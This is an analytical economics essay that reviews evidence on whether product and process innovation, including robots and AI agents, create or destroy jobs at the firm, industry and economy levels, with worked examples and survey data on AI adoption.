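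Other studies disagree about which kind of innovation goes with job growth. Bianchini and Pellegrino (2019), in *Innovation persistence and employment dynamics*, followed Spanish manufacturers for more than 20 years and measured how many years in a row each had innovated. Persistent product innovation went with faster and more lasting job growth, while persistent process innovation made no difference. They note that an earlier study by Triguero and colleagues found the reverse, with job gains from persistent process innovation and none from persistent product innovation.

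A separate group of studies explains a firm's employment by its output, wages, investment and innovation, which is usually measured by research spending. Ugur, Churchill and Solomon (2018) combined 35 of these studies in *Technological Innovation and Employment in Derived Labour Demand Models*. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz summarise the result as a small positive effect of innovation on employment that varies widely between studies. This is weak evidence about new processes, since research spending leads mainly to new products. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also describe newer European studies of the technology firms buy as new machinery, which suggest that it may reduce employment, but only by a limited amount.

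### Why the process estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the surveys measure process innovation. A firm that upgrades one machine and a firm that automates a whole factory both answer "yes". Arenas Díaz and colleagues consider this the main weakness of the model, because the answer doesn't show how important the new processes were or how many the firm introduced. How important an innovation is clearly matters for products. When Lachenmaier and Rottmann counted only new products for which the firm had applied for a patent, the estimated effect on employment was about 23% in the same year. Too few firms patented a new process for a useful comparison.

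The answer also doesn't show what the process was for. UNSW BusinessThink's *A hidden growth engine* describes research that separates processes that make existing goods cheaper from those that make new kinds of product possible. Peters's German results, which show more displacement at firms that had cut costs, are consistent with this distinction. So is an older German study by Zimmermann, cited by Lachenmaier and Rottmann, which used a survey question specifically about labour-saving technology and found that such technology had contributed to the fall in employment in 1980.

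The same technology can produce different estimates of displacement, because the model largely misses savings that firms pass on to customers through lower prices. Suppose a new process saves 5% of labour in two industries. If firms in the first pass on 20% of the saving and competition forces firms in the second to pass on 80%, the estimated displacement is 4% in the first and 1% in the second. Estimates would therefore vary between countries and periods even if every firm had bought the same machine.

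The process coefficient leaves out the many firms that change their products and processes together. For example, a bank that uses agents both to process loans and to offer a new advice service would count only as a product innovator. Bianchini and Pellegrino point out that a new product often requires a firm to rethink how it produces. Economists are still studying how the combination affects jobs. *Innovation and Employment Churning* (2026) examines whether firms hire and dismiss workers differently when they introduce both kinds of innovation together.

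### What this means for premise 1 and for services

Premise 1 is fairly well supported for products, if it means that new products create jobs when they add to a firm's total sales. For processes, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that firms need less labour to produce the same output, and the effect is typically small. In developed countries, a firm that introduces new processes but no new products needs perhaps 1% or 2% less labour for the same output over two or three years. There is little evidence from manufacturing for the stronger claim that such firms end up with fewer workers, and the best long-run German data contradict it.

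AI agents mostly do office work, so services matter more for the forecast than manufacturing. The average coefficient for process innovation in services is −0.03. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz also cite a study of 16 European countries in which Dachs and Peters found significant displacement in manufacturing but none in services. These results might seem to suggest that service firms can adopt agents without needing fewer people.

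The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some displacement. Even if all 46 were independent, their average would be accurate only to within about 0.8 percentage points, so a measured displacement of 0.8% is still possible. If firms passed on 80% of their savings, process innovations could have reduced the labour needed for the same output by about 4%. The estimates do make it unlikely that past process innovations in services typically saved 20% of labour, unless firms passed on nearly all of the gain. But those innovations were mostly earlier kinds of software, equipment and delivery methods, so their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of agents if agents save much more labour.

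An average near zero can also hide losses in particular industries. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that Evangelista and Savona studied Italian services in the mid-1990s and found that innovation was associated with more jobs at small firms and in industries with a strong scientific and technological base. It was associated with fewer jobs at large firms and in banking, insurance and other financial services, which used information technology heavily.

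## Why job gains at one firm can be job losses for an industry

Nearly all the estimates so far describe individual firms, but a forecast for a whole industry also depends on what share of an innovator's extra sales is taken from competitors. Harrison and colleagues put bounds on this effect, called business stealing, only for product innovators, not for firms with cheaper processes.

### One adopter and one rival

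Suppose two firms share a market, and each employs 100 people to make 1,000 units a month. One of them installs a machine that cuts its labour per unit by 20%, and it lowers its price. Its sales rise to 1,375 units, so it now needs

100 × 0.8 × 1.375 = 110 workers.

The other firm keeps its old process. Its sales fall to 850 units, and it now needs only 85 workers. The adopter has gained 10 jobs and its rival has lost 15, so the industry has lost 5, even though customers buy 11% more than before.

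An economist who follows only the adopter would report job growth of 10%. Comparing the two firms makes the error worse. Economists usually estimate a technology's effect by subtracting the growth of firms that did not adopt it from that of firms that did, assuming both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Here that gives 10 − (−15) = 25%, because the rival's loss is added to the adopter's gain.

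To find the effect on the industry, economists have to separately estimate what happens to jobs at rival firms or compare whole industries. They have done both for industrial robots, the best-studied process innovation of recent decades.

### Robots in French and Spanish factories

*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) followed 55,390 French manufacturers that were active from 2010 to 2015. Only 598 bought robots in those years, but these included 12 of the 21 firms with more than 5,000 workers and accounted for about 20% of manufacturing employment. Total hours worked grew by 10.9% more at the firms that bought robots than at similar firms in the same industry. The difference falls to 5.4% when larger firms count for more, as they should in an estimate of total jobs.

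Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the effect on rivals by using the fact that many firms sell in several industries. Two firms with the same main business can face different amounts of competition from robot users, depending on what else they sell. A firm lost 2.5% of its employment for every 10 percentage points of its markets held by robot-using rivals. Once the regression included this effect, the adopters' own employment gain shrank to 3.5% and was no longer statistically significant.

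They then combined the two effects for manufacturing as a whole:

0.20 × 3.5% − 0.156 × 25% = 0.7% − 3.9% = −3.2%.

Firms that adopted robots had a 0.20 share of employment. On average, weighted by employment, robot-using rivals held a 0.156 share of a firm's markets. The implied loss for a firm whose rivals all use robots is 25% of its jobs. The job gains at adopters made up for less than a fifth of the losses at their rivals.

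The size of the net loss is uncertain. Sampling error in the rivals' effect alone adds a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a version with broader industry controls gives a total of −1.2%. Acemoglu and colleagues also compared whole industries. In their four estimates, employment growth was between 1.4% and 2.9% lower where robot users' share of employment was 20 percentage points higher, but all four are less than two standard errors from zero.

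The paper acknowledges that firms that expect to grow may also be the ones that buy robots. If so, their rivals would have lost some of those jobs even without the robots. There is some evidence that robots played a part, because exporters that adopted them cut their export prices by roughly 1% to 7%, but only the estimates weighted by employment are statistically significant.

*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020) found a similar pattern in Spain, using an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to adopt robots, so the researchers gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled the adopters. Within four years, adopters employed about 10% more people than comparable firms. In an industry where robot users' share of sales rose from zero to half, firms without robots lost about 10% of their jobs.

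The 10% gain is relative to other firms in the same industry and year, so it has the same flaw as the 25% in the two-firm example. If firms without robots shrank by 10%, a 10% lead means that adopters hardly grew. The simplest version of the regression for rivals supports this interpretation. In an industry where robot users have half the sales, it implies that adopters employ only about 1% more people than they would if nobody used robots. That gain would be too small to offset the 10% loss at other firms, so the industry as a whole would have lost jobs.

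The evidence on rivals is weaker than the evidence on adopters. Koch and colleagues repeated their analysis using the number of robots in each industry instead of robot users' share of sales. They described the results as similar, but the estimated job losses at firms without robots were no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found weak evidence that firms without robots were more likely to close as robots spread, which would add to the losses.

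### Why another French study found job gains

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020), in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?*, also studied French manufacturing, from 1994 to 2015, but reached the opposite conclusion about industries. When an industry's stock of industrial equipment grew by an extra 1%, its employment grew by an extra 0.41%.

A later version, *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2022), found, however, that a firm's investment reduced employment at its competitors. The disagreement is about whether the adopters' job gains are larger than these losses.

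Aghion and colleagues attribute the net gain to foreign competition. If the rival in the two-firm example is in another country, French industry gains 10 jobs and the 15 lost jobs do not appear in French data. Consistent with this, the 2020 estimate was 0.40 for industries that exported more than the median and a statistically insignificant 0.11 for the rest.

Their price data also fit this explanation. An extra 1% of equipment went with a fall of 0.05% in an industry's prices and a rise of 0.374% in the value of its sales. For so small a price cut to attract so many customers, the price elasticity would have to be

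1 + 0.374 ÷ 0.05 ≈ 8.5.

People do not usually switch readily from one type of product to another, such as from furniture to clothing, but they may well switch between French and foreign versions of the same product.

Growing demand could be a simpler explanation for the same figures. It leads an industry to buy machines, hire people and sell more, even if the machines did not create the demand. The 2022 version addresses this problem by looking at the makers of the machines. Suppose Italian producers of textile machinery gain customers in the rest of Europe. Their machines have presumably become better or cheaper, which gives French firms that already buy from Italy a reason to invest, regardless of their own sales. With this method, the industry estimate rises to 0.93.

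But the comparison between more and less open industries still relies on simple correlations. The 2020 estimates for the two groups are just under two standard errors apart. In the 2022 version, which sorts industries by imports, the estimates are 0.40 and 0.17, or 1.6 standard errors apart. The evidence for job gains in French industry is therefore stronger than the evidence that foreign competition explains them.

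Openness to trade also can't be the main reason the two French studies disagree, since both cover French manufacturing. They more likely disagree because Acemoglu and colleagues counted firms that bought robots, whereas Aghion and colleagues measured all industrial equipment. In an update of their paper under its original title, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that robots make up less than 0.30% of spending on equipment. A factory that adds a second, identical production line has more equipment and needs more operators, but it has not automated anything.

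Regional studies of France also suggest that the estimated effect on jobs depends on what is measured. In a discussion of research on robots, Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Aghion, Antonin and Bunel that found negative effects on regional employment. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) used the broader measure of equipment and found that areas with more investment gained jobs and had higher wages.

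The studies also differ in which firms they include. Acemoglu and colleagues used only firms that were active throughout the five years, so they missed jobs at new firms and jobs lost when firms closed. When Aghion and colleagues limited their 2022 estimate to surviving firms, it fell from 0.93 to about 0.55. New firms accounted for a good part of the gain, so leaving them out may make the effect of robots look worse than it was. But 0.55 is well above zero, so this difference alone cannot explain why one study found losses and the other found gains.

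The robot studies are probably the closer guide to AI agents, because a firm usually adopts an agent to do work that its staff would otherwise do. Many office services, such as legal advice and bookkeeping, also have mostly domestic customers, so more of the rivals' losses would fall within the same country. Services that firms can easily buy from abroad, such as call centres and software, may be closer to the case of the French exporters.

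### Whole industries and their customers

Industry data include both adopters and their domestic rivals, so business that one group takes from the other cancels out. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz describe a study by Bogliacino and Pianta (2010) of manufacturing and service industries in eight European countries between 1994 and 2004. Employment did better in industries that earned more of their turnover from new products and spent more on research per employee. It did worse in industries where more firms innovated to cut labour costs and in those that spent more on innovative machinery per employee.

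Bogliacino and Pianta's result supports premise 1 better than the firm-level evidence does, at least for innovations meant to save labour. Unlike Peters's estimate for German cost-cutters, it allows output to change, so it includes any extra sales that lower costs brought to the industry. Its main weakness is that causation could run the other way, since falling sales may lead firms in a declining industry to cut labour costs.

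A study by Cirillo and colleagues, also described by Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, is useful for forecasting the effects of AI agents because it separates office workers from other workers. It covers industries in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the UK between 2002 and 2011. When the economy was growing, process innovation was associated with lower employment of managers and clerks. In the downturn, it was associated with lower employment in all four groups studied, which also included craft and manual workers.

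Even a whole industry can gain jobs at another's expense. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give the example of smartphones, which replaced cameras, music players and fax machines. A study of phone makers would show that product innovation created jobs, and the losses would appear in other industries' figures.

An innovating industry can also lose jobs while other industries gain them. Suppose the two firms in the example make packaging. Cheaper packaging lets food producers lower their prices, sell more and hire 6 people. The packaging industry has lost 5 jobs, but the two industries together have gained 1.

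Autor and Salomons (2018) looked for effects like this in 19 developed countries between 1970 and 2007. According to Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, Autor and Salomons measured technological progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output not explained by increases in labour, capital and other inputs. Rising productivity reduced employment in the industry where it occurred, but job gains in customer industries and the extra demand created by lower prices offset those losses.

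This is the strongest evidence here against a pessimistic forecast for the whole economy, but it applies to technological progress in general. Total factor productivity does not separate new processes from new products, and it can rise for reasons largely unrelated to saving labour. The data end in 2007, well before AI agents.

New products can also reduce employment in the industries that buy them. In a separate study of Spanish manufacturing between 2005 and 2015, Arenas Díaz and co-authors found such losses at downstream firms, mainly among low-skilled workers. They attribute the losses to new products that improved the customers' production processes. Cheaper packaging helps a food producer sell more without changing how many cooks it needs, whereas a better machine may replace some of them. An AI agent sold to an insurer could similarly replace some of the insurer's workers.

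Other economists compare local areas, which lets them count people who lose a factory job and find work in another industry nearby. According to Koch and colleagues, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in affected areas of the US, one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points. Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in Germany, where jobs moved from manufacturing to business services. Comparisons between areas cannot detect effects that reach every area equally, such as jobs created across the country when goods become cheaper.

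### What each level leaves out

The same innovation can therefore add or remove jobs, depending on which firms are counted. The table uses the packaging example and assumes the packaging firms and their customers are in the same country.

| What the study covers | Jobs in the example | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting firms | +10 | Labour saved and extra sales at the adopter | Losses at rivals, closures and new firms |
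| Adopters and surviving rivals | −5 | Sales that move between existing firms | Closures, new firms and foreign rivals |
| A whole national industry | −5 | Closures and new firms as well | Jobs at suppliers, at customers and abroad |
| Linked industries in one country | +1 | Gains and losses at customers and suppliers | Jobs abroad |

Imports complicate the last two rows. If a foreign firm adopts the new process first and takes customers from domestic producers, the domestic industry loses jobs without having innovated. A study that relates employment only to domestic innovation will miss the cause. If domestic firms adopt first and win customers from abroad, national data show a job gain but leave out the jobs lost in other countries. Aghion and colleagues note that their results cannot show what happens to employment across several countries combined. If firms everywhere adopt AI agents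 at about the same time, they cannot all gain jobs by taking customers from one another.

Estimates at the wider levels are closer to what a forecaster wants to know, but their evidence about causes is less reliable. Firm surveys record which firms adopted a technology and when. Industry data usually contain only a rough measure of innovation, such as research spending or productivity, and many other things change over the same years. A forecaster also cannot add up estimates from different levels, because the −5 for the industry already includes the adopter's +10.

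Job gains at individual firms are an especially poor guide to industry employment when a technology spreads quickly. Only about 1% of the French manufacturers bought robots between 2010 and 2015, so adopters could win customers from many rivals. An office can start using an AI agent without building or refitting a factory, and its competitors can soon do the same. If both firms in the example cut their labour per unit by 20%, neither has a cost advantage, and the industry keeps its 200 jobs only if total sales grow by 25%.

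## Whether an AI agent is a process or a product innovation

Most examples so far have treated an agent as a way to do existing work with fewer people. This matches premise 2 of the pessimistic forecast, that AI agents are mainly process innovation, which optimists reject. Part of the disagreement comes from asking whether the technology itself is a process or a product innovation. The survey definitions classify what a particular firm has changed, so the same agent can be a product innovation for the firm that sells it and a process innovation for the firm that uses it. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz give the example of a new AI algorithm whose supplier hires data scientists while the banks that adopt it need fewer clerks.

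Older technologies were also both product and process innovations. Dosi, Piva and colleagues (2019) point out in *Embodied and disembodied technological change* that ploughs, fertilisers, tractors and harvesters were new products for the industries that made them and new processes for farmers. Farm employment fell dramatically, but a full count of the effect on jobs also has to include the jobs in making and distributing tractors.

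### Suppliers and users

Dosi and colleagues tested this link on data from 19 European countries between 1998 and 2016. In their model, upstream industries do research and develop better machines and programs, which downstream industries buy either to expand or to replace what they already have. Upstream industries include software, telecommunications and machinery, while downstream industries include banks, insurers and shops. Most makers of AI agents would therefore be upstream, and many users would be downstream.

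In the model, a firm replaces old equipment when the saving in wages repays the price quickly enough. If new software costs €20,000 and saves €3,000 a month in wages, it pays for itself in about seven months, and a firm that wants its money back within a year will buy it. Firms therefore replace equipment sooner when their suppliers improve their products or when wages rise.

The table shows the estimated effect on employment of a 1% rise in each kind of spending, with standard errors in brackets. The last column converts the estimates into jobs for an average-sized industry, in 2010 dollars.

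| Spending | Industries | Change in employment | Jobs per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Upstream | +0.011% (0.006) | +1.3 |
| Investment to expand | Downstream | +0.005% (0.002) | +0.7 |
| Investment to replace | Downstream | −0.064% (0.011) | −6.0 |

The signs of the coefficients fit the idea that one firm's product is another's process, but their sizes are doubtful. The regression holds each industry's value added (roughly, its output) fixed, so it leaves out the jobs that suppliers gain by selling more, which is the main way a new product creates employment. It also includes the previous year's employment, with a coefficient of 0.964. If replacement spending stayed 1% higher permanently, the yearly effects would add up to a loss of 0.064 ÷ (1 − 0.964) ≈ 1.8% of jobs, which is hard to believe.

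Dosi and colleagues also had no direct record of what firms replaced. They used depreciation in the national accounts, which they concede tax rules can inflate. They described the job loss from replacement as statistically less robust in a working-paper version, but as highly significant in the 2021 article. A firm that pays a monthly subscription for an agent usually records it as a running cost rather than an investment, so this method would miss much of the spending on agents.

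*The Effect of External Innovation on Firm Employment* (Arenas Díaz, Barge-Gil and colleagues, 2022), the Spanish study mentioned in the previous section, tests the same link with data on individual firms. It adds the share of sales from new products among a firm's rivals, suppliers and customers to Harrison and colleagues' equation. It weights each supplying industry by how much the firm's own industry bought from it. The data cover 3,201 manufacturers between 2005 and 2015, and a product counted only if it was new to the market.

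Firms needed about 2% less labour over two years when new products made up 10 percentage points more of their suppliers' sales (standard error 0.7). Ten points is a large difference, since the average share was only 6.4%. New products in customer industries had no significant effect, and new products at rivals reduced labour by 1.7%.

The authors attribute the rivals' effect to business stealing. This is puzzling, because the equation subtracts the growth of old-product sales, which should already reflect customers lost to a rival. The remaining effect is a change in the labour a firm needs for given sales, which is what premise 2 predicts for suppliers. Because the result is only about labour for given sales, it does not show whether the users ended up with fewer workers.

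The study's finding that the losses fell mainly on low-skilled workers is also weaker than it looks. For the same 10-point difference, the estimated effect on employees with a university degree is close to zero, but the data are also consistent with a loss of nearly 4%. The finding therefore offers little reassurance about agents, which do a good deal of graduates' work.

### Hard cases

Some uses of agents are hard to classify under the *Oslo Manual 2018*.

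A bank that installs an agent to answer customers' questions about their accounts changes how it provides support but not the accounts themselves, so this is a process innovation. But the agent may also improve the service. The manual treats automatic payment in a taxi as a new service to the passenger. An agent that replies at three in the morning, in a language nobody at the call centre spoke, changes the customer's experience at least as much, so the bank could reasonably report both a process and a product innovation.

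A coding agent inside a software firm is a process innovation too, because developing products is one of the manual's business functions. Classifying it is difficult because the firm may use the time it saves to build something new. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, describe an extreme case at the AI company where they work. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and the company was producing more code per person. If the extra code becomes a program that customers pay for, the firm has a product innovation as well. Until then, it has only lowered the cost of producing code. Human attention also limits how much of the output a firm can use. Even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

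Suppose a new company uses an agent to check leases for €30 each, and its customers are tenants who would never have paid a lawyer €300. This is a product innovation, since the company has brought a new service to market. If an established law firm already checks leases and uses the same agent to cut its price to €30, it has a process innovation. The tenants get the same check at the same price in both cases, and the classification differs only because the law firm already sold lease checks.

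When an agent speeds up research, the process innovation may come years before the product innovation. A drug company that uses an agent to choose which compounds to test has changed its research process, but any resulting drug may reach the market in a later round of the survey, and perhaps from a different firm. The research itself may also create fewer jobs than it used to. In Dosi and colleagues' model, suppliers spend their whole research budget on researchers' wages, so a bigger budget always means more researchers. But a company can increase its research budget without hiring more researchers if it spends the extra money on computing power for agents.

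The label is clearest for a start-up whose two founders use agents to write, sell and support a new accounting program. The program is a product innovation if it differs significantly from what is already on the market. But this example raises doubt about premise 1, because the new product has created only two jobs.

### New sales and the people they need

A forecaster learns more from asking whether a use of agents creates sales that would not otherwise exist, and how many people those sales require, than from labeling it a process or product innovation. The answers often differ between uses with the same label.

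| Use of the agent | Survey label | Sales that would not otherwise exist | People those sales need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's support agent | Process, perhaps also product | Few, unless better support attracts customers | Staff to run the extra accounts |
| Coding agent | Process | Only if customers pay for the extra software | Engineers to check it, sales and support staff |
| €30 lease check | Product or process, depending on the seller | Most, if the tenants would have gone without | A few lawyers for difficult cases |
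| Research agent | Process at first | Possibly many, but years later | Trial, factory and sales staff |
| Two-person start-up | Product | Few, if customers switch from other programs | Almost none |

The research agent counts as a process innovation, but it could lead to more jobs than any other use in the table. The start-up is a product innovation, but it could reduce employment in its industry if it takes customers from firms with larger staffs.

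Suppose a law firm with 20 staff uses agents to do its existing work with 5 fewer people, and also launches a cheap new service that brings in €1 million a year. Its existing work brings in €100,000 per worker. If the new service needs as much labour per euro of sales (a β of 1), it employs 10 people. Suppose its customers would otherwise have spent €300,000 at similar firms, which therefore lose 3 jobs. The industry's net employment effect is

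10 − 5 − 3 = +2 jobs.

With the same agent, label and sales, if the new service needs only a fifth as much labour (a β of 0.2), it employs 2 people and the industry loses 6 jobs.

### What firms use AI for

The best official evidence on how businesses use AI comes from the US Census Bureau, which added detailed questions to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers of about 117,000 businesses. The response rate was around 10%, so the results could be biased if firms interested in AI were more or less willing to reply than others. The results also cover all kinds of AI, from chatbots to agents, rather than agents alone.

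From November to January, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. These firms were larger than average and accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports an overall share of 19.8% by early May.

Of the businesses using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, distribution and the sourcing of supplies were the least common. Nearly all of these uses would count as process innovation under the *Oslo Manual 2018* if the changes were significant.

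However, the survey questions push answers in that direction, because a business that is asked which functions use AI will describe its internal processes. The German innovation survey also offers products and services as an answer. *Adoption of AI by Firms* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2025) reports that 68% of German firms with AI used it in their products and services in 2023, compared with 53% in production and logistics. Firms could give both answers, and AI in a service may mean only that staff use it to deliver the same service faster. Still, the German figures are the strongest evidence against the claim that AI is almost purely a process technology. They date from before agents could do much office work.

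Bonney and colleagues also found that 66% of the firms reporting an effect on tasks used AI only to augment them, meaning that it helped workers with their tasks without replacing any or creating new ones. Including firms that also used AI to replace or create tasks, the share using it to augment tasks was 91%. Among firms where AI replaced tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a small number.

These figures don't rule out displacement, because augmentation is compatible with process innovation. A clerk who drafts letters twice as fast with AI still does the drafting, but the firm needs half as many hours per letter. Workers do report saving time. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks. Among those who had used it in the previous week, a quarter thought it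 had saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours.

The evidence is less clear on what workers do with the saved time. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload* describes a survey of 750 US small-business owners and operators. Among employers who said AI had mostly improved the speed or quality of work, 65% said their staff used the gain to produce more or better work. The survey recorded employers' impressions and did not measure output or sales. The same article describes a field experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Active users of an AI tool spent two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers detected no change in the number or mix of tasks these workers did.

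### Use by workers and deployment by firms

Two percent of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had reduced their employment, but only 18% were using AI in any function. If the 2% is a share of all firms, as the wording suggests, about one in nine firms using AI reported a reduction (2 ÷ 18 = 11%).

Bonney and colleagues found that firms were more likely to report a fall in employment if they used AI in more business functions, or if they invested more in adapting their operations to it, for example through training and new workflows. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the regression included those two factors.

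A plausible explanation is that a worker who saves an hour with a chatbot keeps the hour or fills it with other work, while a manager who gives an agent a whole stream of invoices can leave a post unfilled. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, fits this account. The companies said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI, and they described few layoffs but less hiring.

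The regression shows only a correlation, though. A firm that uses AI in ten functions has more places where a cut could occur than a firm that uses it in one, and a firm already planning to shrink may adopt AI in many functions to save money. In the same analysis, firms with broader use of AI also performed better commercially. That could mean AI brought them new sales, or that successful firms can afford more AI.

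The result matters for agents because they are well suited to deployment by the firm. An employee has to ask a chatbot questions, whereas a firm can connect an agent to its customer records and leave it to handle routine requests. If the correlation is causal, a shift from chatbots to agents would bring more job cuts even if the share of firms using AI stayed the same.

Data on what people do with agents are scarcer and come mostly from the companies that sell them. Anthropic analysed 1.2 million anonymised sessions with Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported in *Anthropic推Claude Cowork AI 用户多用于业务辅助任务* (2026) that 33.4% of sessions concerned business processes and operations, such as turning scattered information into a report, preparing checklists for new staff and reconciling spreadsheets. Another 16.4% produced slides, documents and proposals.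 Anthropic describes these as tasks that surround people's main work.

About half of the sessions were therefore mostly internal office tasks, with little sign of new goods or services. This supports premise 2, with two reservations. A session that prepares a winning proposal counts the same as one that tidies a spreadsheet, although only the proposal brings in sales. A session count also doesn't cover companies that build agents into their own services, where product innovation is most likely.

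Surveys of workers show a similar mix for AI in general. In Census Bureau data reported by CBS News, 37% of workers who used AI on the job most often used it to search for information or technical help, 32% to write, 27% for administrative tasks and 12% for customer support. All of these uses can save labour on existing output without requiring the employer to sell anything new.

### Whether the distinction is too blurred

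If one agent can be a product at a start-up and a process at a law firm, a sceptic could conclude that the distinction is useless for forecasting, because the estimates for product and process innovation don't seem to apply to anything in particular. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz partly agree, saying that the two kinds can be hard to tell apart in data on AI, as they were for earlier information technology.

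Defenders of the distinction can reply that the model of Harrison and colleagues does not depend much on labels, since it uses the value of new-product sales. Suppose the bank's support agent lets it serve the same customers with 10% fewer staff, and total sales stay the same. If the bank reports only a new process, the saving appears as a displacement effect of 10%. If it reports all its accounts as significantly improved products, its old-product sales fall by 100%, new-product sales replace them in full, and the saving appears as a β of 0.9. Employment falls by 10% under either label, leaving aside the general productivity trend.

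The reply works well for describing the past but less well for forecasting, because the forecaster has to borrow coefficients from earlier innovations before the bank's own results are known. If the forecaster labels the agent a product innovation and uses the usual β of about 1, the predicted job loss is zero. If the forecaster labels it a process innovation and uses the average for developed countries, the predicted loss is about 2%. Both predictions are far from 10%, so choosing the right label would barely help. The forecaster lacks an estimate of how much labour this agent saves.

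New-product sales can also be a misleading measure. Customers usually pay nothing extra for a support agent, so its value to them may never appear in turnover. A firm's new-product sales also include sales taken from competitors. And when a process innovation makes an old service cheap enough to attract people who had never bought it, as with the law firm's €30 lease check, the new demand counts as growth of an old product.

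Premise 2 therefore holds in a limited form. Most organisations that use agents seem to use them to do existing work with less labour, and far more organisations use agents than make them. In Germany in 2023, 70% of firms with AI had bought it from others, while about 15% had developed it themselves, according to Czarnitzki and colleagues. But a few very successful new services could supply most of the new jobs, and a count of firms or sessions gives those services no extra weight.

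Economists could measure this balance directly. The German innovation survey that Czarnitzki and colleagues used is part of the Community Innovation Survey, which also contains the question on new-product turnover. Using the same firms' answers on AI use and turnover, economists could compare new-product sales at similar firms with and without AI, and estimate β separately for each group. However, firms with many new products may be the most eager to adopt AI. Czarnitzki and colleagues found that offering new products was the only business strategy significantly associated with adoption, so a simple comparison would attribute to AI sales that some of those firms would have made anyway.

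## What has happened to employment where AI is made and used

Estimates from earlier innovations do not show how much labour AI saves or how many jobs its products support, so economists have also followed the firms that develop AI, the firms that use it and the workers whose tasks it can do. In studies of developers, economists mostly treat AI as a source of new products, and the evidence predates agents. In studies of users and workers, they mostly treat it as a new process, and the latest evidence runs to mid-2026.

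### Firms that develop or invest in AI

Firms that invested early in AI generally grew, as two studies cited in *Displacement or Augmentation?* (Chen and Wang, 2024) found. Babina and co-authors (2024) linked investment in AI to faster employment growth, which they attributed to new products. Alderucci and co-authors (2020) found that employment also grew faster at firms with AI-related inventions. Both results fit the product half of premise 1, although both studies were done before agents spread through offices.

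Neither finding shows what caused the growth. *AI and Productivity*, by Acharya, Shao and Xu, says that studies such as the one by Babina and co-authors measure AI investment by counting job advertisements for people with AI skills. A firm that is already expanding will probably advertise more jobs of every kind, including AI jobs.

Chen and Wang dealt with this problem by using the fact that US patent applications go to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient than others. A firm can therefore end up with more AI patents for reasons unrelated to its growth. Chen and Wang sorted more than 140,000 AI inventions from 2007 to 2023 by what the AI does, then tracked employment by occupation at the listed US firms that made them.

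The effect depended on the kind of AI. Inventions for engagement, learning or creativity increased employment in related occupations and raised the firm's productivity. Inventions for perception, such as image recognition, reduced employment in related occupations and lowered the firm's operating and wage costs, as a labour-saving process would.

These estimates count jobs at the inventing firm but leave out any losses at its customers. A lenient patent examiner also makes the firm more likely to get exclusive rights to an invention it already has, so some of the added jobs may have come from competitors who could no longer copy the invention.

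Acharya and colleagues used dated records of the software at each firm's sites to study firms that installed AI products. Their sample was 2,600 listed US companies outside finance that filed patents between 2011 and 2021. After adopting AI, firms obtained more patents than firms that had not yet adopted it, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Adopters also spent more on research and employed more inventors, but their operating costs did not change significantly.

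This supports the argument in the previous section that a process innovation in research can lead to new products later. But a patent is not yet a product, and a larger team of inventors is weak evidence about a firm's total employment. Productivity also fell at firms without AI while it rose at adopters, which could mean that adopters took some business from the other firms.

### What executives report and expect

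Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

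These expectations imply that output growth would make up for a little over half of the labour saved, since output would grow by 0.8% but would have to grow by about 1.4% to keep employment level. Compensation was much stronger at the manufacturers Harrison and colleagues studied, where extra sales were 1.4 to 1.5 times the labour saved.

NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary of the same research, dates the survey to November 2025 to January 2026 and reports that about two-thirds of the expected reduction would come from hiring fewer people. US executives expected a cut of 1.2%, larger than the average. About 3,000 US employees, asked about their own firms, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%. Executives make the hiring decisions, so their answer probably deserves more weight, but the disagreement shows that there is still little evidence to base a forecast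 on.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives in the same winter for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives reported that AI had essentially no effect on employment in 2025. Their expectations for 2026, weighted to represent the US economy, imply a loss of about 0.4% of jobs, or 502,000, with a plausible range of 78,000 to 925,000.

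| Sector | Expected change in employment due to AI, 2026 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services | −0.12% | −62,000 |
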